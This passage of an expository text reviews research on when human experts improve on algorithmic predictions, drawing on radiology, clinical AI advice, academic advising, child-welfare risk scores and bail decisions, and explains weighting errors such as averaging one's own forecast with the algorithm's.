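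The researchers also prove that if the hospital predicts Y from the physician's judgment within each group, using a straight-line fit, the mean squared error is lower than that of any model in 𝓕 by at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. Suppose half the patients in a group come to harm, and the physician admits 70% of those who do and 30% of those who do not. The covariance is then 0.10. A model that cannot tell these patients apart can do no better than predicting 50% for everyone, which gives an error of 0.25. Using her judgment lowers the error to 0.21 if α is close to zero.

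For the bleeding patients, 𝓕 was the set of decision trees with at most three successive splits, which produced seven groups. The physicians' decisions still predicted harm in some of these groups. But across all patients, using those decisions lowered the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

Consulting physicians selectively looked more promising. One policy consulted them for only one group of patients and automated decisions for the other six groups, which contained 86% of patients. It admitted 54% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77% for the physicians, and 97.4% of those who did. The researchers do not recommend using it because clinical guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who need it. A more cautious policy automated admission only for the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients. Its results were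 identical to the physicians' because they already admitted everyone in that group.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah used the same method to look for cases where people read the same information better than algorithms do. Eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists assessed 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, neither the algorithms nor the radiologists were clearly better. But all eight algorithms marked 148 of the patients, nearly 30%, as having the condition, so their results could not separate the sick from the healthy within that group. The radiologists could do so to some extent, using only the X-rays. One of them correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in the group while identifying 84% of the sick ones.

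The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not. That radiologist therefore corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 real cases that the algorithms had caught. Using her readings instead of the algorithms' for the whole group would have added one correct diagnosis, while using a second radiologist's would have resulted in nine fewer. Their readings contain information, but a hospital would have to combine them with something else, or care much more about false alarms than about missed cases, to benefit much from them. The comparison may also slightly overstate the radiologists' accuracy, since the correct answer was the majority vote of five others, who may share their habits of reading. The eight algorithms are several years old, and a current model might use the X-ray alone to tell some of the patients with the condition from those without it.

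### When the expert's action changes the outcome

Experts often act on a case to change its outcome, whereas a prediction can leave the outcome unchanged. Suppose students whose advisers tell them to book an appointment go on to get lower grades than other students with the same X. The advisers may have spotted students in trouble and helped them a little, or the advice may have been useless or even harmful.

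Schechtman and colleagues adapted the test to this problem. They call an action expertly targeted when three things are true. It improves the student's chances, the adviser took it because of something outside X, and it helps students with that circumstance more than it would help others. In symbols, the condition that the action helps is

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), X, V) > P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), X, V),

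where A = 1 means that the adviser takes the action, and "do" means setting A deliberately instead of observing who happened to receive it. The researchers prove that records of X, A and Y alone can never establish expert targeting, because a world with it and a world without it can produce exactly the same data.

They therefore tested the weaker claim that A and Y are related among students with the same X. If so, the action changes outcomes for some students, the advisers act on private information, or both. Since good advisers may concentrate on students in difficulty, the researchers looked for links between the action and bad outcomes as well as good ones.

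The data come from a randomised trial of intensive advising that began in 2016. Advisers used regular reviews and an algorithm's warnings about students at risk. After cleaning, the records covered 424 students, 3,507 meetings and 20 types of action. Five types showed a statistically significant link after correction for the number of tests.

| Adviser's action | Outcome | Direction of link | p-value |
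|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | Positive | 0.04 |
| Tell student to book an appointment | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | Negative | 0.04 |
| Correct the timetable | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | Negative | 0.05 |
| Warn about progress towards the degree | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term | Negative | 0.05 |
| Recommend a timetable | Enrolled the next term | Positive | 0.04 |

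Judging by the advisers' notes, private information plausibly explains some of these links. For instance, two students wanted to put off a mathematics course. One was uneasy about the course and had a realistic plan to take it in the summer, and the adviser agreed to a withdrawal. The other wanted a break from mathematics but was short of credits, and the adviser urged the student to take it on time. Other notes point to a simpler explanation, since students who ask for next term's timetable probably intend to come back whatever the adviser recommends.

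Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were potentially expertly targeted, but this figure counts every action of the five types, 5,615 out of 8,385, and the test cannot show which of them drew on private information. X also held only the current semester and what the university knew when the student enrolled, such as school grades and family finances. A system that followed grades during the degree would already have some of what counts as private here. Of the 166 reasons that the researchers identified for telling a student to book an appointment, 109 were low engagement, typically a missed or unbooked meeting, which any booking system could also record.

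In the trial, the programme raised the graduation rate at Georgia State by 7% after six years. But the trial tested the whole programme, which had far fewer students per adviser than usual, so it cannot show how much the advisers' discretion contributed. None of the other participating universities had a significant gain.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

In August 2016, the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County began showing its call workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflected the chance that a child would be removed from home or that someone would report the family again. The worker decided whether to send an investigator. If a child's score for removal was 18 or more, the screen showed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

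The county later discovered the fault that had replaced some inputs with zeros. Most of the scores workers saw had been right or nearly right, but some were badly off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recognised that the fault had created something close to an experiment that would be unethical to run on purpose. For 11,802 referrals up to December 2017 in which workers had a real choice, they compared the decisions with both the score shown and the correct score, calculated afterwards.

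Workers sent an investigator in 66% of flagged cases, but in only 57% of those flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They were less successful with scores that were too high, where the difference was clear only at the top of the scale.

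The workers had the call itself and full access to the county's records, which still held the correct entries. They had also learned the job before the score existed. A worker who reads the file and forms her own view will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even if she doesn't suspect an error. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If Allegheny's workers did the same, the large gap at scores of 11 to 15 is what one would expect from people using their own judgment.

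Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in an extended version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 23,626 referrals from before and after the score was introduced, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. For cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the screen had shown too low a score. Error correction can't fully explain this, since workers who completely corrected for the mistake would only have made the odds equal. The researchers warn that the fault did not affect cases at random, and the affected families may have been in more danger than even their correct scores implied. The flags did influence workers somewhat, as the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower when a flag was wrongly missing than for other understated scores.

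The study provides little evidence on whether children were better off. It measures decisions against the algorithm's own corrected score, so it mainly shows that workers often agreed with the score the algorithm should have displayed. Later events provide some evidence. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose risk the screen had understated and to 15% of the others. But offering services is another decision by the same agency, and this outcome is missing for every family that workers chose not to investigate. The study also does not show whether overriding correctly computed scores, which were the majority, did good or harm.

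The Colorado trial has better evidence on outcomes. Grimon and Mills randomized which households workers could see the score for, covering 4,681 children, and then followed the children through hospital records. Where workers had the score, injury admissions were 21% lower, and a combined index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Workers with the score investigated no more families overall, but they chose different ones. Their notes suggest that because the score summarized a family's history, they were freer to consider what had changed at home. The trial shows that the score helped workers who had information the algorithm lacked. The law ruled out testing the score without workers, but Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

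De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who had never done the job without a score would catch as many errors as those who had. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. Following a good score closely is not in itself a mistake, but if newer workers do so because they have had less practice reading files, they will be less able to catch the error the next time the inputs are wrong.

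## How people misjudge when to depart from the algorithm

The hotline workers in Allegheny County departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones. Useful overrides depend on that skill, but experiments suggest that many people have little of it. They tend to decide how much to trust an algorithm in general and then apply about the same trust to every case, even when they have information the algorithm lacks.

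### Too little trust and too much

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm despite good reason to think it more accurate, especially after seeing it make mistakes. Behavioral Scientist describes an experiment in which people predicted how well MBA students would do. In practice rounds, they saw that an algorithm's predictions were generally far better than their own. Most still declined to use the algorithm, even though they could earn money for accuracy. The researchers suggested that people dwelt on the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes far more than on their own, more ordinary ones.

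Automation bias is the opposite fault, a tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough. Some evidence suggests people do this too. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

These results are compatible, because a person can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer her own opinion to both. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), people worked in pairs on a task that involved drawing balls from an urn. They gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws. The task involved no algorithm, so part of what looks like algorithm aversion may be people's general habit of discounting evidence they did not gather themselves. Agarwal,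 Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) likewise found that when fact-checkers made too little use of an AI's predictions, overconfidence in their own judgment mattered more than distrust of the AI.

Aversion and automation bias both describe how much a person trusts an algorithm on average. Persuading people to trust it more, or to trust it less, will not cure either if the same person trusts it too much in one case and too little in the next.

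### Averaging two forecasts

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call the central mistake naive advice weighting. A person makes her own forecast, then settles on a point between it and the algorithm's. She gives the algorithm's forecast about the same weight every time, whether or not she has private information about the case.

In the bakery formula, the manager moved the algorithm's forecast by a fraction of what she perceived about local events. A manager who averages does something different. She starts with a complete forecast, which includes her own guess at ordinary demand, the part that the algorithm already estimates from past sales. Call that guess m(X), and suppose she knows V, the effect of local events, exactly. The gap between her forecast and the algorithm's is then

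[m(X) + V] − a(X) = V + [m(X) − a(X)].

She should add all of V to the algorithm's forecast. The part in brackets is only her disagreement with the algorithm about weekdays and seasons, and she should ignore it if the algorithm handles those better. If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's, she adds half of V and half of that disagreement.

Suppose the algorithm forecasts 100 loaves on each of four days, and that 100 is the right figure for ordinary demand.

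| Day | Her guess at ordinary demand | Effect of local event | Her forecast | Halfway between the two | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 120 | 0 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Spring fair | 110 | +40 | 150 | 125 | 140 |
| Autumn fair | 80 | +40 | 120 | 110 | 140 |
| Roadworks | 120 | −20 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

On an ordinary day, the baker has no reason to depart from the algorithm. She under-adheres by moving halfway toward her own estimate, and bakes 10 loaves too many. At the spring fair, she knows exactly what the algorithm is missing but over-adheres to it, and bakes 15 too few. Relying more on the algorithm would improve her decision on the ordinary day but worsen it at the fair, and relying less would do the reverse.

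No average of the two forecasts gives the right answer on the other two days. At the autumn fair, she underestimates ordinary demand, so her forecast is 120, and the best forecast, 140, is higher than both hers and the algorithm's. On the day of the roadworks, her overestimate of ordinary demand cancels out her reduction for the roadworks, so she and the algorithm both forecast 100, which is 20 too high. She might well take the agreement as confirmation. On all four days, she would get the right answer by starting from the algorithm's 100 and adjusting only for the local event.

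Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for the habit online by asking people to predict demand for 20 products while they could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants leaned towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, so they followed them too closely when their own private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This made their prediction error 20% to 61% higher.

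Averaging is reasonable when two forecasters make different mistakes and neither has special knowledge, because it cancels some of their errors. It is also reasonable for someone who cannot tell why she and the algorithm disagree. It fails when a person knows much more about some cases than others, which is when a right to override is most useful.

### What radiologists did with AI predictions

The bakery manager can at least list the information the algorithm lacks. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray as an AI has a harder task, because she can't easily tell which parts of her impression the AI's output already reflects.

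In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities for various conditions, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so the history gave radiologists information the AI lacked. This information can help when the image is ambiguous. For instance, a cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and if the patient has no persistent cough, pneumonia is less likely and cancer more likely.

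For each condition, the radiologists stated the probability that it was present and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists who had both the image and the patient's history. The main results cover two broad groups of abnormalities, those in the lungs and those in the heart and central chest.

On its own, the AI agreed with the specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have done better than 86% of them. Seeing the clinical history moved the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, but produced no significant improvement on average, with or without the history.

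This average of roughly zero combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure and when the AI gave a very low probability of disease. They did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range and when the radiologist, without the AI, had been confident that the condition was absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give an uninformative prediction little weight, so seeing it would not make her do worse on average.

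To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI. Their model uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from her own reading).

A radiologist who correctly combines the AI's prediction with her own reading gives full weight to the AI's evidence (b = 1) and to her own (d = 1), and she counts only what the prediction adds to her own reading as the AI's evidence. The researchers call it automation bias if b is greater than d and automation neglect if b is smaller. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence less than a third of the weight they gave their own.

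The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would move in the right direction and stop too soon, so any change the AI made to her decision would be an improvement. A model that included the mistaken assumption of independence fitted the data clearly better than models without it. Amin and colleagues built their theory around the same error.

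An invented example shows how treating an AI's prediction as independent evidence does harm. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill. All 200 have a shadow on the X-ray, and so do 200 of the 800 healthy patients. The AI assigns a 33% probability of illness to 40 of the ill patients, to 80 of the healthy patients with a shadow, and to nobody else. A radiologist who sees a shadow starts with an estimate of 50%. She then sees the AI's 33%, which is above the 20% rate of illness among all patients. If she treats it as independent evidence, it doubles the odds of illness and raises her estimate to 67%. Yet only 40 of the 120 patients with both a shadow and a prediction of 33% are ill, so she should have lowered her estimate to 33%. The shadow already explains why the AI's prediction is above 20%. The new information for her is that the prediction was no higher, even though it took the same shadow into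 account.

With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 54%. Because she underweights the AI, her other mistake moves her only a short way in the wrong direction. A course that taught radiologists only to trust the AI more would make cases like this worse.

On average, the radiologists in the experiment raised their probabilities when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, where a correct combination would have lowered them. When treating the AI as independent would move the probability in the wrong direction, the AI's predictions moved radiologists 0.042 further from the specialists' verdict, compared with an overall average distance of 0.22. When doing so would move the probability in the right direction and not too far, the predictions moved radiologists 0.095 closer.

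Distrust does not explain the underweighting well. The radiologists had read about the AI's strong record and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. Of all the radiologists, 48% improved with the AI, but neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would. One weakness is that the benchmark is based on five experts' opinions rather than the patients' actual conditions, though the main results held up when it was constructed in several other ways. The AI also dates from 2019, and radiologists who gave a better model the same small weight would waste more of its information.

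### Physicians who followed wrong advice

Most of the radiologists would have done better by following their AI. Several 2026 medical studies examine what physicians do when an AI is wrong and they could notice the error.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) analysed results from 223 people, recruited online, who said they worked as doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were in fact meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in one experiment and did nothing for either group in the other.

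| | Drug works (105 doctors) | Drug does nothing (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Doctors' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
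| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' ratings hardly differed between the two experiments, although the drug's true effect fell from 50 to 0. When the drug worked, the rating of 51 for "lowly sensitive" patients was probably close to the true effect by luck, since doctors gave almost the same rating when the drug was useless. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so the doctors may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have got better anyway.

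The doctors' own decisions also made the error harder to see. When the drug worked, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw how only about three fared without it. Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for the error with "lowly sensitive" patients when the drug did nothing, because the average doctor left about 19 of them untreated and most of those recovered.

Vinas and colleagues accept that it may have been reasonable for the doctors to defer to the AI. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them the AI was untested. These facts justify their early decisions better than they justify the ratings the doctors gave after 60 patients. In the experiment with the working drug, doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels any more closely, so their stated trust in it was a poor guide to how much it influenced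 them.

The physicians in another trial, which NEJM Clinician summarises, did have medical knowledge. The trial gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and let them consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received accurate suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

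The researchers in both of these studies planted the AI's mistakes, but in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, the AI made its own. Its suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which physicians could see it, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis. The researchers also ran the AI in the background of 120 consultations without showing its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of them, and in 19 of those (40%) the physician made the same mistake. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened without the AI. The difference of about 17 percentage points between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so this study gives only weak evidence that physicians adopted errors they would otherwise have avoided.

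*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation in African primary care, found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) of an AI's responses. Clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42. They did not act on it in the other 48. This does not show that clinicians could recognise bad advice, because they may have ignored good advice about as often.

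*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports how often clinicians were right when they accepted or rejected an AI's advice. They diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to its answer in 395 of those, and 96% of these final diagnoses were correct. They rejected its answer in the other 104, and only 32% were correct. That left 71 wrong diagnoses, though the AI may have been wrong in some of these cases too. By comparison, a correct first diagnosis ended up wrong in only 13 of the 499 disagreements. Professors rejected the AI's answer more often than residents did, but they were right in 11 of 26 rejections, about the same rate as senior residents (14 of 30). Junior residents were right in only 8 of 48.

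Physicians appear to accept AI advice too readily in some studies and reject it too readily in others, and much of the difference may come from how often the AI was right. Someone who trusts AI advice to the same moderate degree in every case will follow too much of it when the system is inaccurate and reject too much of it when the system is accurate.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

When researchers plant errors, they choose how often the AI is wrong, so their experiments can show that physicians are vulnerable to bad advice but not how much harm it does in practice. The simulated consultations suggest that seeing a wrong suggestion makes a physician 17 percentage points more likely to give that wrong diagnosis. If so, the AI in those consultations, which was wrong 36% of the time, would cause about 6 extra errors in every 100 consultations. An AI that was wrong 5% of the time would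 cause fewer than one. A hospital would have to weigh these extra errors against the errors that the AI prevents.

Written cases also remove much of the private information that justifies overrides. Vinas and colleagues removed even more, so that no outside knowledge could affect the results. The doctors in their study saw only a label and an outcome and could only treat or not treat, whereas real doctors have the patient's history and several options. The researchers advise caution in applying the results to real clinics. Doctors there usually know whether a tool has passed any tests, and those with research training might be quicker to question it.

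The radiology experiment comes closer to ordinary work. Radiologists often work remotely on a similar screen, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. But each participant read X-rays from at most 60 patients, too few to show what a radiologist might learn from using one AI for years and finding out later which patients were ill.

### Which remedies helped

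Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies for constant weighting. In one experiment, they told people which variables the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and prediction error fell by 25%. A bakery manager who sees that the algorithm accounts for weekdays but not street fairs has a reason to adjust its forecast for a fair, but not for her opinion about Tuesdays.

In another experiment, they tried to get people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information. Error fell by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* also separates out private information, but there the person reports an adjustment that the algorithm uses as an input, whereas here the person makes the final decision. The 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of what the stronger remedy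 adds.

Both remedies work best when people can separate their own information from what the algorithm has already used. The radiologists had been told that their AI used only the X-ray, but still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading. A radiologist who knew the AI's inputs could infer that a patient's cough was new information, but she couldn't tell which features of the image the AI had already taken into account.

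General education about AI has a weaker record. The physicians misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's output had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not stop the errors from misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do before using a chatbot on a diagnostic exercise, and they still did not reliably tell when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a bonus for accuracy, but it also made no significant difference.

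Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose that an algorithm pick out a few facts about each case for a person to consider, instead of giving a prediction that the person might average with their own. They have not yet tested the idea on people, but in a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts. However, people may not ask why the algorithm chose those facts, and if a designer wrongly assumes that they will draw the right conclusions from what it left out, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

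A common suggestion is that people form their own view before they see the algorithm's. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on stethoscopes that use AI to classify heart and lung sounds, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) recommend that doctors compare the AI's output with what they heard themselves, partly to keep their listening skills from declining. That reason is sensible, but there is less evidence that forming a view first improves decisions. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. Across the whole experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. The clinicians in the ear study also made their own diagnosis first, and two-thirds of their rejections of the AI's answer still ended in a wrong diagnosis, though that study had no group that saw the AI's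 answer first.

A physician who forms her own view before seeing the algorithm's has a record of what she thought, but she still doesn't know when to stand by it. Because she has already reached a complete judgment, she may also average it with the algorithm's, as people tend to do. The bakery example suggests that she should instead start by writing down the facts she thinks the algorithm lacks, but none of these medical studies tested that.

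## How to tell whether overrides help: bail and hiring

In the radiology experiment, the researchers could score every answer because they had a reference verdict for every patient. A court, however, learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases him before trial. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way.

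### What court records leave out

When a judge overrides a bail algorithm to detain someone, the records can't show whether she prevented a crime or jailed a person who would have come to court. They do show what happens after she overrides it to release someone, but those outcomes are easy to misread. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or face a new arrest than those released in line with it. This suggests that the algorithm's recommendations help separate riskier defendants from safer ones. It does not show that the judges made mistakes, since they may have required a higher risk before detaining someone.

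The study covers a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm is a points formula that uses facts such as age, past convictions and current charges. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and a new arrest, and recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judge sees the scores and the recommendation in a report, along with facts that the formula leaves out, such as whether the defendant is homeless. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

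### Comparing at equal release rates

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800 of them. To find out what her discretion did, take the same 1,000 people, rank them by risk score, and suppose that the algorithm releases the 800 with the lowest scores. If the judge agrees with the algorithm's ranking and differs only in how many people she is willing to release, she will have released the same 800, and the two misconduct rates will be equal. If the rates differ, it is because she chose different people. Angelova and colleagues therefore measure the effect of a judge's discretion as

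ΔM = (misconduct rate among those she released) − (misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released at her release rate).

A positive ΔM means the decision-maker's discretion made decisions less accurate. She had the algorithm's score when she decided, so ΔM measures the effect of letting her override it.

In this invented example, the judge and the algorithm agree on 720 of the 800 releases.

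| | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Released by both | 720 | 112 |
| Released only by the judge | 80 | 35 |
| Released only by the algorithm | 80 | 16 |
| Judge's total | 800 | 147 (18.4%) |
| Algorithm's total | 800 | 128 (16.0%) |

The judge detained 80 people, 16 of whom would have caused trouble, and in their place released 80 others, 35 of whom caused trouble. Her discretion led to 19 more cases of misconduct, so ΔM is 2.4 percentage points.

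The court can't observe the 16, because the judge detained all 80 of those defendants. As far as the court can tell, the number could be anything from 0 to 80, which would put the algorithm's misconduct rate anywhere from 14% to 24%. The judge's 18.4% falls inside that range, so the court can't tell from the records alone which of them did better. Likewise, in the real data, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the city's judges could have done worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

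A judge with useful private information detains the defendants who would have caused more trouble than released defendants with the same score. If we fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that both groups would have behaved alike, we make the algorithm's releases look safer than they are and underrate the judge's decisions.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The researchers could do better because the city assigns cases to judges almost at random. Judges rotate through shifts around the clock, so once the researchers account for the time of the shift, each judge sees much the same mix of defendants over many cases.

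In the example, the algorithm's misconduct rate is the rate that would result if all 800 of the lowest-scoring defendants went free. This rate is about the same for every judge because the judges see similar defendants. If a judge released everyone in that group, the researchers could observe the rate directly. If no judge does, they can extend the trend from the judges who come close. Suppose judges who release 85%, 90% and 95% of the group see misconduct rates of 15.4%, 15.6% and 15.8% among the people they release. A straight line through these points reaches 16.0% at a release rate of 100%. That is 128 of the 800, and the judge also released 112 of those 128, so the missing number is 16.

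Angelova and colleagues repeated this for a series of risk-score cut-offs, corresponding to release rates from just under 70% to 100%. They joined the results with straight lines to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate. Luck alone would put some judges above this line and others below it, especially judges with few cases, so the researchers adjusted for sampling error before estimating what share of judges did worse than the algorithm.

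This method allows for judges to differ in how well they predict misconduct. A common way of using randomly assigned judges in effect assumes that they are equally good at it, so it would be poorly suited to studying how much their skill varies.

### How the judges did

The judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, or 15% of the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. That average includes both the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm and the 10% who did better. The researchers also estimate that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants by lottery. The 2022 and 2023 working papers give the same figures. The abstract of the version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 repeats the 90% and the 10%, but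 not the 2.4-point increase or the 69%.

Doing worse than a lottery is less damning than it sounds, because even a useful ranking can beat a lottery only slightly when a court releases most defendants. If the city followed every recommendation, it would release about 84% of defendants, and the misconduct rate would be about 13.8%. A lottery would produce a rate of about 14.7%, the estimated rate for all defendants. A judge who falls a little short of the algorithm can therefore easily do worse than a lottery. The small gap also makes the estimate that 69% of judges did so less reliable. Its standard error is 14 points, and in the 2022 working paper it ranged from 41% to 92% depending on the method used to extend the trend. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm varied much less, from 87% to 98%.

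Money bail may explain much of the worst performance. The main analysis counts defendants as released if they pay bail, so a judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant can afford it. When the researchers counted only releases without money bail, nearly all the judges still did worse than the algorithm, but the share who did worse than a lottery fell to 8%. Angelova and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, because the records don't show whether a judge who set bail wanted the defendant released or jailed.

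According to the study, releasing everyone would also have produced a lower misconduct rate among released defendants (14.7%) than the judges achieved (15.9%). But more defendants would have been released, so misconduct cases would have risen from about 132 to about 147 per 1,000 defendants. Whether keeping 170 more people out of jail justifies the extra 15 cases is a separate question from how well the judges predict misconduct. Comparing decisions at equal release rates avoids mixing the two questions.

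The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, as measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the white defendants more often. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy were more likely to be in that third, although they did not eliminate the gap.

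Some judges seem to be consistently better than others. When the researchers used the earlier half of each judge's cases to predict performance in the later half, judges predicted to be 1 point worse than the algorithm were, on average, 0.69 points worse. But the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show who belongs to the best 10%, so a court would struggle to leave the final say only to its most skilled judges. Experience, politics and legal training did not help to identify them, but former police officers were 25 points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

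The 10% estimate has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or about twice as large. The algorithm was deliberately simple. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

### What the better judges did differently

To study the difference, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a worse group, who each had at least a 90% chance of being less accurate than the algorithm, and a better group containing everyone else. The better group is therefore larger than the 10% and includes judges who may have done slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the worse group's was 3.5 points above.

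Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They also treated the algorithm's inputs similarly. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant on probation or parole than one with the same risk score who was not.

The researchers then built a model of each group of judges that predicted its release decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. Such a model reproduces how the judges usually weigh those inputs, but leaves out most of their private information and inconsistency. At equal release rates, the two models' decisions led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The better judges had a lower misconduct rate than their model, and the worse judges had a higher one than theirs. The way the worse judges weighed the algorithm's inputs accounts for only about 0.7 of their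 3.5 extra points of misconduct. The rest comes from decisions the model could not predict.

This is good evidence that the groups differ in something other than how they use the shared facts, but weaker evidence that the difference is private information. The researchers sorted the judges by their results, so a judge who was merely lucky would also beat the model of herself. Comparing earlier and later cases shows that luck isn't the whole explanation, but it can't show what the better judges knew.

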